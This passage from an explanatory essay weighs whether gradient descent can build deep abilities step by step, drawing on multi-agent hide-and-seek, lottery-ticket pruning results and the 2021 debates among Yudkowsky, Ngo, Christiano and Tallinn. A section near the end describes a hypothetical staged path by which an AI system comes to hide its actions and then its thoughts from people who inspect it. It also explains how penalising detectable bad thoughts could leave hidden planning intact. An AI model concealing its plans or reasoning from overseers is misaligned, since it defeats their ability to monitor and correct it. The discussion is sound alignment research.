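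A well-known experiment at OpenAI produced a similar escalation by gradient descent. Baker and colleagues described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents could also lock an object in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare at the start of each game. The researchers gave no reward for touching or moving objects. The strategies appeared in this order:

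- Seekers learned to chase and hiders learned to run away.
- After about 25 million games, hiders used boxes to build shelters and block doorways.
- After about 100 million games, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and climbed over the walls.
- About 10 million games later, hiders locked the ramps out of the way before the seekers could move.
- After about 380 million games, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and travelled to the shelter on top of it.
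- Hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well.

Each new strategy in hide-and-seek made the next one useful. Seekers had little use for ramps until hiders built shelters, and hiders had no reason to lock ramps until seekers used them. But this progression depended on the researchers' choice of a world with convenient objects, and on a simulator that let agents move a box while standing on it. The agents also needed 25 million games to discover shelters, far more than a child could play.

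The experiment gives only modest evidence that the agents could reuse what they had learned. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks that tested memory and the handling of objects. On three of the tasks, the trained agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch, but not on the other two. Much of what they had learned may have been specific to hide-and-seek.

### Maps in blind agents

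A second experiment with trained agents resembles the work on crawling. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to reach a given location inside simulated houses. The agents could not see and sensed only their own movement and their position relative to the goal. After training, they reached the goal about 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses, often by following the walls.

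The researchers then copied an agent's memory from the end of a trip into a second agent and had it make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts, skipping many of the first agent's detours and dead ends. It could do this only if the memory held information about the layout of the house as well as a list of past moves. A separate network could also reconstruct parts of the floor plan from the memory alone.

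Nobody had rewarded the agents for making maps. A partial record of where the walls are helps an agent avoid getting stuck, so agents could plausibly progress in small steps from following walls to remembering a layout. However, the main tests used agents that had finished training. They show that training to move around can produce a map, but not whether the map developed gradually or appeared suddenly, late in training.

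### What training on fixed data lacks

Several things helped these learners that a network does not automatically get when gradient descent trains it on a fixed set of data.

The most obvious difference between an infant and a network that learns from a fixed record is that the infant can act. An infant who wonders whether an object makes a noise can bang it. The network can't choose its next observation, so it can't run an experiment to reduce its own uncertainty. This is a smaller handicap if the record contains many experiments by other people, such as somebody tampering with the barometer. But those people chose experiments to answer their own questions, and they often leave out facts that are obvious to anyone with a body, such as how a soft hammer feels when it hits a table.

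Children also start with a great deal of structure. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* lists features of the human hand that may be adaptations to stone tools, including the proportions of the thumb and fingers, and suggests that infants' early hammering may be an inherited pattern of movement. Stout reports that the brain circuits involved in toolmaking are more extensive in humans than in chimpanzees, a gap that supporters of the threshold view also cite. So evolution has already supplied much of what a child needs to go from banging to hammering in a year or two. A new network has a human-designed architecture but random weights. The speed of children's learning is therefore poor evidence about how quickly gradient descent could learn the same skills. It's fairer to compare the whole of training with evolution and childhood together.

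The one advantage that fixed data can supply in abundance is a record of steps that other people have already worked out. Text contains the results of thousands of years of work, including manuals, proofs and accounts of failed attempts. Toolmakers 600,000 years ago had nothing comparable. A network also gets plenty of practice at using what it reads, because it has to predict the next word over and over. But people leave steps out when they write. A text that gives an answer without the working is like a finished handaxe without a teacher. Bai and colleagues found that small networks failed to learn multiplication from that kind of data. Researchers can sometimes fix this by writing out the missing steps or arranging them in a useful order.

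A fixed data set also does not change in response to the learner. As a network masters the easy examples, most of its remaining error comes from harder ones, so up to a point it progresses from easy to hard. But no new difficulty appears when it finds a trick that works. The frozen and replayed parasites in Avida are a close parallel, because a record of past opponents was better than no opponents but worse than opponents that reacted.

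Most of these limits apply to the text-only system that Shah and Yudkowsky discussed, not to gradient descent itself. Baker and colleagues and Wijmans and colleagues both used gradient descent to train agents that acted in a world and saw the results. Developers of language models now combine the two methods by training a model on text first, then letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it for success. The first stage can provide some of what a child gets from evolution and culture, and in the second the model can learn what its own actions cause.

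## The lottery-ticket view: training picks out what chance supplied

A neural network starts with random weights, but a large enough network might contain useful structure by chance, as Yudkowsky suggested about GPT-3.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the idea its name. They compared a random network to a pile of lottery tickets, a few of which have starting weights that happen to suit the task. Discussions of their work often mix up three claims:

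- The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone from the same starting weights, matches the whole trained network.
- The lottery ticket conjecture is that ordinary training works by finding such a subnetwork and training it.
- The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights.

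LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, has a reference page titled *lottery ticket hypothesis* that credits Frankle and Carbin with a mix of the conjecture and the strong hypothesis. But their experiment supports only the first claim in the list.

### The pruning experiment

Pruning a network means fixing some of its weights at zero, which removes those connections. Researchers already knew that they could often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But when they gave the small network that remained new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin tried giving it back its old starting weights:

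1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the weights closest to zero, for example 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network. To shrink it further, return to step 3.

One of their networks, LeNet, had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. After about seven rounds, 21% of the weights (roughly 56,000) remained. This smaller network reached its best performance on held-back images 38% sooner than the full one. With 13.5% of the weights left, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the original's. With 3.6% left (fewer than 10,000 weights), it was still about as good as the original.

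The gains were bigger for three larger networks that learned to sort small photographs into ten categories, a standard test called CIFAR-10. The percentages in brackets are the share of weights remaining when each network did best.

| Network | Weights | Greatest speed-up in learning | Greatest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
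| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the surviving connections but gave them new random weights. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the network with its original starting values learned 2.5 times faster than the one with new values and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the advantage did not come from the pattern of connections alone.

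*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reported weaker results for deeper networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, the original starting values were no better than new ones at the usual learning rate. Winning tickets appeared only when the researchers raised the learning rate gradually at the beginning of training. In his later thesis, Frankle instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, a change known as rewinding. VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still learn as well from new random values. The original values helped only after heavier pruning, so a network with plenty of spare weights may not need lucky starting values.

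Frankle and Carbin also found that a winning ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights do, rather than starting close to their final values. In these experiments, then, chance supplied a good starting point for learning, not a finished skill. The ticket could still have learned its task through a series of small, useful steps, as the incremental view holds.

### The untested conjecture

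Frankle and Carbin proposed their conjecture to explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. A large network contains more subnetworks, so training has more chances to find one with good starting weights. They wrote that they "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" this.

Their experiment can't settle the matter because the researchers train each winning ticket by itself. In the full network, the slope for any one weight also depends on the other weights, including those they later prune, so the same connections might develop quite differently there. The researchers also choose which connections to keep only after seeing the trained network.

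A discussion under Kokotajlo (2020), *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had taken the hypothesis to mean that some subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, and that training reinforces it while dampening the rest. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, replied that the original experiment did not show this.

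Kokotajlo thought the ticket at the start and the ticket at the end must be the same, since researchers find the first by resetting the second. Otherwise, training would have to destroy one ticket and build another "on exactly the same spot". Filan replied that he thought this did happen, because a ticket's weights would change in response to the rest of the network over a long training run.

Filan then found the source of the confusion. The tickets that Frankle and Carbin found by resetting trained weights are easy to train but don't perform well before training. Other researchers had found subnetworks that do perform well before training, but not by resetting a trained network. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added a correction to his question.

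### Subnetworks that work without training

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) looked for subnetworks of the second kind. They took a network that still had its random starting weights and applied a mask, which is a list of the connections to keep. With the right mask, the network classified 86% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Guessing gets about 10% on either task.

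Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found much better masks with a method they called edge-popup. It gives every connection a score and uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. After each batch of images, gradient descent adjusts the scores but never the weights. A useful connection's score rises, and the connection may then enter the subnetwork.

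They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a network called Wide ResNet-50. The subnetwork they found had 20.6 million random weights and classified 73.3% of images correctly. ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights, got the same score. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

In the most successful version, chance supplied only the sign of each weight, and all the weights in a layer had the same size. Choosing a mask therefore meant choosing which positive and negative connections to keep. When the sizes were random too, the score on ImageNet fell to about 68%.

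The idea also works when the method chooses among several random values for each connection. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that two to eight options per connection were enough to match ordinary training. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied masks to a transformer for machine translation. Their subnetworks reached 98% and 92% of a trained transformer's score on two standard tests. Part of that success came from training, because the subnetworks used an already trained embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Without it, their scores on a common measure of translation quality fell from 34.1 to 29.5 and from 25.2 to 17.3.

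There is some overlap between these subnetworks and the original winning tickets. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) used repeated pruning to select 10% of a small network's connections, then restored the random starting weights and did no further training. The network classified 64% of clothing images correctly, compared with 9% for a random choice of connections. Filan had said that a strong result like this would do much to convince him that the two kinds of ticket are the same.

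But the mask came from a trained network, so it already contained information about clothing. Zhou and colleagues say that masking "behaves like training". Setting a weight to zero changes what the network computes, and using the training data to decide which weights to zero is a form of learning.

### Why the subnetworks exist: adding up random numbers

Mathematicians can prove that a large enough random network contains a good subnetwork. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gives the first such proof. The idea is to take any trained network as the target and copy it piece by piece. For each weight in the target, a very wide random network will contain a connection with nearly the same value. Keeping those connections and pruning the others gives a close copy.

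This approach needs an enormous random network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the size by adding several random weights together to imitate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.38 and six random connections have these weights:

0.83, −0.61, 0.27, −0.35, 0.94, −0.12

The closest single weight is 0.27, which is off by 0.11. But if the six connections run side by side, their effects add up, and pruning can choose which ones to include. Keeping four of them gives

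0.83 − 0.61 + 0.27 − 0.12 = 0.37

which is off by only 0.01. Six numbers offer 64 combinations, and each extra number doubles the total. To get within 0.001 of a target with a single weight, the number of random draws has to be proportional to 1,000. With sums, it only has to be proportional to the logarithm of 1,000.

To copy a whole network, one set of random connections handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones, because most units in these networks output zero when their input is negative. This requires an extra layer for each layer of the target, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

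For a target network 100 units wide and 5 layers deep, the formula of Malach and colleagues requires a random network about 2.5 billion times wider than the target, while that of Pensia and colleagues requires one about 6 times wider. Both figures leave out constant factors and the extra width needed for greater accuracy. For two-layer networks, Pensia and colleagues proved that no pruning method can work with a much smaller random network.

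*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the result to transformers without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network. GPT-3 has such layers, so the proof doesn't quite cover it. If a similar result holds for GPT-3, Yudkowsky was right that its random weights contained impressive abilities, but only in a weak sense. The proof of Pensia and colleagues guarantees that a single random network contains a close copy of every target network of a given shape, so some masks would produce a network that writes good English and others one that writes nonsense. Similarly, a long string of random letters contains any short sentence you like if somebody deletes the right letters, but everything specific to English comes from the choice of what to delete.

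### The best case for luck

The lottery-ticket view matters most for abilities that seem to need several parts at once. According to the incremental view, training can build such an ability only if a partly working version is useful. If chance has already put the parts together, training can skip the stage where each part is useless without the others.

In the earlier example, five weights were multiplied together and each started at 0.01, so gradient descent had almost no slope to follow. A network could instead contain 1,000 separate copies of that product, with every weight starting at a random value between −1 and 1. In about 1 copy in 64, all five weights would be more than 0.5 away from zero and their product would have the right sign. Around 16 copies would therefore start with slopes millions of times larger than before, and gradient descent could strengthen them immediately, even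 though they arose by chance and were not built step by step.

This sounds promising because a network contains so many subnetworks. Each connection is either in a subnetwork or out of it, so a network with N weights contains 2^N subnetworks. For LeNet's 266,000 weights, that number has about 80,000 digits.

Ramanujan and colleagues estimate the probability that a network contains no good enough subnetwork as roughly (1 − *q*) raised to the power *S*, where *q* is the probability that any one subnetwork is good enough and *S* is the number of subnetworks. If *q* is one in a trillion, a network of 40 weights has about a 33% chance of containing no good subnetwork. With 50 weights, the chance is practically zero. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share most of their connections, and *q* shrinks rapidly as the required circuit gets more complicated. The subset-sum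 proof is more reliable because it doesn't depend on either simplification.

### Would this explain the gains from scale?

If luck provides the tickets, larger networks should have better ones. Kokotajlo asked whether this supports the scaling hypothesis, which he defined as the prediction that many kinds of network besides transformers would also improve substantially as they got bigger. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, answered that it depends on how ticket quality varies. Bigger networks would improve very slowly if very good tickets are only slightly better than ordinary ones (a short-tailed distribution), but they would keep finding better tickets if a few are vastly better than the rest (a long-tailed distribution).

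Human height is short-tailed, so the tallest person in a million is only a little taller than the tallest in a thousand. Wealth is long-tailed, and the richest person in a million may be many times richer than the richest in a thousand.

However, doubling the number of weights squares the number of subnetworks. If ticket quality followed a bell curve and every subnetwork were an independent draw, the best ticket's advantage over the average would grow with the square root of the number of weights. In a network 100 times larger, the best ticket would be about 10 times further above average. Overlap between subnetworks would reduce this advantage, but even a short-tailed distribution might allow steady gains.

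A long tail would also make results depend heavily on the random start, since one network might contain an exceptionally good ticket that another lacks. One reply on the forum cited a paper in which variance first rises and then falls as networks get wider. But the writer Gwern pointed out that "variance" means several things in these discussions, so it isn't clear that the paper measures how much results depend on the random start.

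Ramanujan and colleagues found direct evidence that larger random networks contain better subnetworks. On CIFAR-10, they made the network wider while keeping the size of the subnetwork fixed, and the subnetwork's accuracy improved. Their method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the connections, the range where the number of possible subnetworks is greatest.

It is much less clear that tickets account for the gains from scale in ordinary training. A larger network can also store more facts and represent more complicated procedures, so it could improve without lucky starting weights. Size also doesn't always help. When Bai and colleagues gave their multiplication network 12 layers instead of 2, it had far more subnetworks but got stuck in the same way.

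### The counting objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an untrained network already contains something like a dog detector, because there are far too many possible functions for a network to contain most of them by chance. A function that answers yes or no about just 10 black-and-white pixels must answer for each of 1,024 possible images, so there are 2 to the power 1,024 such functions, a number with 309 digits. If each unit in a network computes one function, even billions of units would compute only a tiny fraction of them.

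A dog detector is more likely to appear than a typical function, because it follows a pattern instead of giving arbitrary answers. Wentworth accepted this but thought there would still be far too many equally special functions.

One response was that, under the proofs, the random network needs to be only moderately larger than its target, because it contains so many subnetworks. Wentworth replied that those subnetworks detect dogs only after someone has pruned all the other connections. Before pruning, those connections feed into the same units and change what they compute, so there may be no unit whose activity has much to do with dogs.

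Wentworth's objection is weaker for small parts. When another participant asked whether random networks might contain edge detectors, he agreed that this was plausible. A unit that looks at a 3-by-3 patch of a grey image responds to a vertical edge if its three left weights are negative and its three right weights are positive. Random signs produce this arrangement about once in 64 tries, and the first layer of Conv-2 has 64 such filters. A detector that needs 100 particular signs would turn up about once in 10³⁰ tries.

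On this argument, chance can supply the first few parts of a deep skill, but the odds of getting the whole skill shrink exponentially with the number of parts. Something still has to combine the parts, so it still matters whether the halfway stages are useful. Wentworth himself suggested that the tickets might be small adjustments to the whole starting network instead of pieces of it (the tangent-space version).

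Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They put it at about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. A network of that size has about 10 to the power 9 million subnetworks, but even that many independent draws would almost certainly not produce a match.

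The comparison is rough because the method is more likely to underestimate the probability than to overestimate it, and because many other networks could predict text equally well without behaving just like this one. It also concerns a whole network, while the pruning proofs use a random network larger than the target. Still, the comparison makes it very unlikely that a random network with the same number of weights as a trained language model already contained a working one.

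### Existing is not the same as being found

A good subnetwork is useful only if training can reach it. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that the existence of good subnetworks at the start doesn't imply that gradient descent will find them or concentrate on them.

Malach and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every kind of data. Edge-popup often finds a good one in practice, but its success depends on settings such as how many connections to keep in each layer. In the clothing experiment, its accuracy fell from 78% to 61% when Christopherson and colleagues reduced the share of connections it kept from 10% to 5%. Their own method, which doesn't require setting that share separately for each layer, also scored 78% when it kept 10% of the connections.

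These methods also search differently from ordinary training, which adjusts the weights and keeps every connection. Edge-popup leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to adjust the scores that decide which connections stay.

The six random connections show how much that can matter. Four of them formed a ticket within 0.01 of the target weight, 0.38. Suppose ordinary gradient descent trains all six together, with an input of 1. Their weights add up to 0.96, so the output is 0.58 too high. The slope for every weight is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16, because a small increase in any weight raises the output by the same amount.

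Each update therefore lowers all six weights equally. Training ends when each has fallen by about 0.097, and they become approximately

0.733, −0.707, 0.173, −0.447, 0.843, −0.217

These add up to the required 0.38, apart from a small rounding error. But gradient descent has not removed the two connections outside the ticket or treated the four inside it differently. It found a solution close to where it started, rather than the one pruning would have produced.

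In a network with several layers, slopes differ from weight to weight, so training could favour some subnetworks over others. To find out whether it picks out one that was promising from the start, we need to study how the full network's weights change during ordinary training, because this cannot be inferred from a proof that tickets exist.

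## The threshold view: some abilities have no useful halfway form

A few small parts of a deep skill may arise by chance, but training still has to combine them. The threshold view holds that some combinations are almost useless until nearly every part is in place, so gradient descent has hardly any slope to follow before then.

Yudkowsky made most of the arguments for this view in 2021, in conversations with several people. In a note on the first conversation, with Ngo, he asked readers not to present any single reply as his main argument, since his replies depended on what the other person doubted. So the view rests on several arguments, and refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the others.

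Ngo had pointed out that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without being much of an agent (a system that pursues goals). Yudkowsky thought this was because gradient descent had not yet "run across sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns". He suspected that adding more layers to the same design would not be enough to produce general intelligence. Later that month, in an exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, he added that gradient descent memorises shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write anything into genes. A network can therefore learn from more data than any animal and cover many subjects without generalising much beyond them.

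In an essay he shared on 25 September, Ngo doubted that memorising and understanding are so separate. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system eventually has to understand them abstractly and infer parts of one from another. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires more abstraction. But he thought a particular design's understanding could stop deepening before reaching human depth, as designs before the transformer had struggled with patterns that transformers could learn.

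On this view, gradient descent could still reach deep patterns. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in October, Ngo imagined researchers training a model on scientific papers until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but he thought such a system would probably have passed the point where shallowness kept it safe, perhaps because the shallow things it had learned added up to something deep.

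Yudkowsky also expected shallow methods to achieve a lot in mathematics. He thought a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, by memorising many patterns of proof and searching widely. In a comment on Ngo's essay, he accepted that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem about numbers, before it ended the world. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence against the threshold view. The view is also hard to test, because he put the threshold at tasks like designing working nanomachines, which nobody can try out cheaply or early.

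### How smooth changes can produce a threshold

In the October conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that complicated systems often have thresholds as well as smooth stretches, and that people imagine a single smooth curve "only in ignorance" of the details.

Nuclear reactors are one of his examples. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons, and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last. After 10,000 generations, about 45 neutrons remain. If the ratio is 1.001 instead, there are about 22 billion. A tiny change in the design, such as a little more uranium, can take a reactor from the first case to the second.

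Carl Shulman, who also researches the future of AI, remarked in a comment on Ngo's essay that long chains of reasoning can have a similar effect. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step wrong 10% of the time finishes about one project in 38,000. With an error rate of 1% it finishes 37%, and with 0.1% it finishes 90%.

Whether this makes the skill hard to learn depends on what training rewards. If every correct step lowers the loss, gradient descent has a slope to follow throughout, and only the finished projects appear suddenly. If training rewards only finished projects, a system that makes mistakes in 10% of its steps gets almost no useful signal. So a sudden jump in results supports the threshold view only if the half-built ability also leaves the loss almost unchanged.

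Many of Yudkowsky's examples concern only results. He said, for instance, that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. But the brothers learned from those prototypes, so building them was worthwhile even before one could fly under its own power.

His account of science comes closer to supporting the threshold view. He thought science involves some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and a few very deep ones, and that it doesn't work unless all the "lego blocks" are available. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has one of the blocks needed for nanotechnology, but it can't invent or use new concepts.

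Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI can't, which makes each block useful as soon as it exists. Yudkowsky accepted that companies would make money from industries where AI does one step and people do the rest, but he expected them to stop there. Ngo's point also applies to training. Developers can reward a system for a single block while people supply the others, which splits one large gap into several smaller ones.

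### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky used driving to explain why a deep pattern generalises widely once training finds it. He told Ngo that it would be very hard to build a system that is good at driving red cars but nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Steering, braking and predicting what other drivers will do are the same in both, so the system would have nearly everything it needs to drive a blue car, even if it had never trained on one and never needed to drive one.

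He thought that many seemingly unrelated abilities are connected in this way. People prove theorems partly by reusing ways of thinking that their ancestors developed for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. An AI system that learned to prove theorems using the same underlying ways of thinking might therefore be close to being able to make tools and manipulate people.

Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know how an ability works will imagine it is more separate from other abilities than it really is. For example, what theorems and manipulation have in common is much less obvious than what red and blue cars have in common. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that ignorance can also make abilities seem more connected than they are. Someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them might assume that anything that can hear can also see.

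Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't establish a threshold, because a learner who slowly gets better at driving red cars also slowly gets better at driving blue ones. The comparison explains how widely an ability applies. The argument that an ability can appear abruptly rests mostly on human evolution.

### The short step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky points out that brains shaped for making handaxes turned out to be good for building nuclear power stations. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many genes separate humans from chimpanzees. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky concluded that a small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life can produce one that generalises far more widely.

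He suggested that the change might have been that humans gained the ability to reflect on what chimpanzees already have: perception, some control over what they imagine, concepts, and memory for both events and skills. He put chimpanzees at 95% or more of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. The contrast is real, though the percentages are figures of speech and not measurements.

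The example shows that minds with this property are possible and that a search with no foresight found one. It's weaker evidence that evolution went through a period when improvement brought no benefit. Chimpanzee brains are useful to chimpanzees, and every generation between our common ancestor and modern humans survived long enough to have children. Reproductive success may have increased gradually even if the abilities of the resulting brains changed abruptly.

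### Propeller planes and jet engines

Christiano based his reply on this distinction. He argued that evolution produces continuous change on the narrow measure it optimises but can produce very fast change on others. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". A chimpanzee's life has little to do with technology or science, so we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at both. Evolution had not been selecting for those abilities, so the easy improvements were still available. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expected them to make such improvements as they go.

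That September, Yudkowsky restated Christiano's argument in an exchange of comments with Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and now funds AI safety research. In Yudkowsky's version, evolution built a jet engine by accident when it came across a sophisticated organism that needed only a few alterations, whereas an industry that made money from speed would have built simple propeller planes first. Tallinn suspected that this was not the strongest form of the argument.

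Yudkowsky then asked why evolution had not produced propeller planes. They might not have helped an organism reproduce, or there might have been no series of small, useful steps leading to them.

The difference matters for gradient descent. If only the reward was missing, developers can add it by training a system on the intermediate task, much as rewards for simpler functions helped programs in Avida reach a harder one. If there was no path, an extra reward would be useless, because no small change to the system would earn any of it. We can't tell from human evolution which answer is right, because it happened once, under one set of rewards.

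Yudkowsky accepted a weak version of Christiano's argument. He called GPT-3 a "paper airplane" that biology could not have produced, and he thought gradient descent was somewhat more likely than evolution to pass through partly general systems. But he doubted that such systems would have long to change the world before somebody built a more capable one.

Tallinn asked why evolution stayed near the human level for at least ten thousand generations if a small change had given our ancestors such general intelligence and more intelligence would have helped them reproduce. He took this plateau as evidence that progress beyond the human level is not extremely steep. Yudkowsky's possible answers included that the rewards ran out before humans reached the point where further progress became easy, and that people who invent something like science capture little of the benefit themselves.

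### Was culture the threshold?

Ngo drew almost the opposite conclusion from the small evolutionary gap between chimpanzees and humans. He thought a major change in how their brains work was unlikely, because the brains are so similar and had so little time to diverge. He attributed the human advantage to bigger brains, to small changes in motivation and attention that make infants focus on language and imitation, and to growing up surrounded by culture.

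He argued that culture can produce a jump because it is very sensitive to how accurately people copy each other. For example, if each generation invents five techniques and passes on 90% of what it knows, the total levels off at about 50 techniques. At 99%, it levels off at about 500. A modest improvement in copying gives the culture ten times as many techniques, even though nobody reasons more deeply than before.

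If this explains the human jump, we should not expect AI to repeat it. Networks learn from human culture from the beginning of training, so gaining access to it can't cause a sudden jump later. Ngo also thought our ancestors' progress was unusually sharp because they had no other intelligent species to learn from. They would have developed more gradually if they had, and AI systems can learn from us.

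Yudkowsky granted in October that human history contained a threshold to do with "communication or culture or whatever", but he objected to treating it as unique. He said people expect the story of AI to be smooth because they don't know it yet, and that they should expect other odd thresholds in it. As an example of how the two stories differ, he said that human brains can't grow or merge, while developers can run more and more of an AI system. Ngo replied that in practice it was still hard to improve a trained network by giving it more computation.

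Ngo's account predicts that chimpanzees with human-like instincts for cultural learning, brought up in a rich culture, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. Nobody can run that experiment. The nearest evidence comes from chimpanzees such as Washoe, which people raised like human children, and Ngo called those results only moderately impressive and very uncertain. His explanation is plausible enough to weaken the inference from human evolution to a threshold in AI, but it leaves open whether some deeper change in the brain made culture possible.

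### Five stages, from repeating to hiding

Tallinn wanted a more concrete account of how ordinary training could produce a system that first plots openly and then learns to conceal its plotting. Yudkowsky answered by describing five stages. The last column of the table shows how Tallinn tried to match each stage to a known kind of program.

| Stage | What the system does | Tallinn's comparison |
|---|---|---|
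| 1 | Repeats behaviour that worked before, without imagining results | A system that learns by reward and has no model of the world |
| 2 | Uses a model of the world to find new actions that it expects to work | A program that searches through possible futures |
| 3 | Makes plans that last longer than one round of a game | A deeper search that remembers its state between rounds |
| 4 | Hides its actions, having worked out how people would react to them | The same search, with people in its model |
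| 5 | Hides its thoughts, having worked out that people can inspect them | None that he could write |

Tallinn and Yudkowsky both found the last stage hard to turn into a simple example. Yudkowsky saw the sharpest breaks between stages 1 and 2 and between stages 4 and 5. He called the step from stage 3 to stage 4 "nearly trivial" by comparison.

A system that already plans around obstacles can plan around people without a new kind of mechanism, once it knows enough about them. Moving from repetition to imagination is harder, because remembering more responses does not give a system a model that can predict the result of an untried action. To hide its thoughts, a system also has to model its own thinking and how people will interpret it.

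The break between repetition and imagination matters most for whether gradient descent can build planning. The network in the text adventure crossed it in small steps. It learned to predict what follows a command, and then those predictions began to influence its choices. Yudkowsky also allowed that gradient descent on sufficiently deep and abstract patterns that had worked before might produce stage 2.

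He also agreed that MuZero, a DeepMind system for playing games, had reached stage 2, although he thought its models did not generalise much. MuZero learns to predict how a game will develop, but its designers wrote the procedure that searches through those predictions. People therefore supplied the part of the ability that training might have struggled to find.

Yudkowsky did not expect gradient descent to lead easily from stage 1 to hidden thoughts. He described a simpler route to the same danger, in which developers penalise every bad thought they can detect while training the system on problems that require deep planning. The penalties would remove the thoughts that might have served as a warning, and the planning would survive in forms that the developers can't detect.

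### Learning that happens outside the weights

Gradient descent might need to build only part of a deep ability. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argued in 2022 that AI systems will at some point start to generalise far beyond their training, an event he calls the "sharp left turn". The systems could then master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for the most impressive things they do. He points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

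He compares general ability to a well that systems slide into. Systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, and a system that has learned some of these lessons can learn the rest more easily. He thinks this doesn't depend on an AI system rewriting its own code, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their brains.

In a second essay, Soares imagined a conversation with a researcher who expects every gradient update to make a system slightly more capable and slightly closer to what people want. Soares replied that he expects "many of the cognitive gains to come from elsewhere". Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI system could similarly gain abilities by running experiments, keeping notes and improving its methods while its weights stay the same. Soares therefore treats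 culture as a reason to expect a jump, whereas Ngo used it to explain why AI should develop more smoothly than humans did.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects this use of the human example. He says the argument assumes that training will create an inner process that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them.

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Genes carry very little of what a person learns, so each child has to start again, and most human knowledge had to accumulate outside the genome. Gradient descent stores what a model learns directly in its weights, and the next update starts from those weights. Developers can also keep updating a system while it is working. If it discovers a better method on Monday, they can train it on that method on Tuesday. Training then remains the main way that abilities build up.

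Today's language models fall somewhere between these two pictures. They solve harder problems when they write out long reasoning, without any change to their weights, but many of them learned to reason that way effectively through further training. Even if Soares is right about where most of the later gains will come from, gradient descent first has to produce a system that is good enough at learning to make them. Learning from notes and experiments may be useful long before a system is very good at it, so gradient descent could still build that ability gradually.

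## When each step needs the one before: the mathematics of staircase functions

Whether gradient descent can build an ability gradually depends on how much a partial version of that ability reduces the error. Nobody knows how to calculate this for planning or science, but mathematicians can calculate it exactly for some simple puzzles, and they have used these to study when small steps are enough.

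Each puzzle has *d* inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer, called the target, depends on only a few of the inputs, and the network has to learn from examples which ones.

### Two targets that end in the same term

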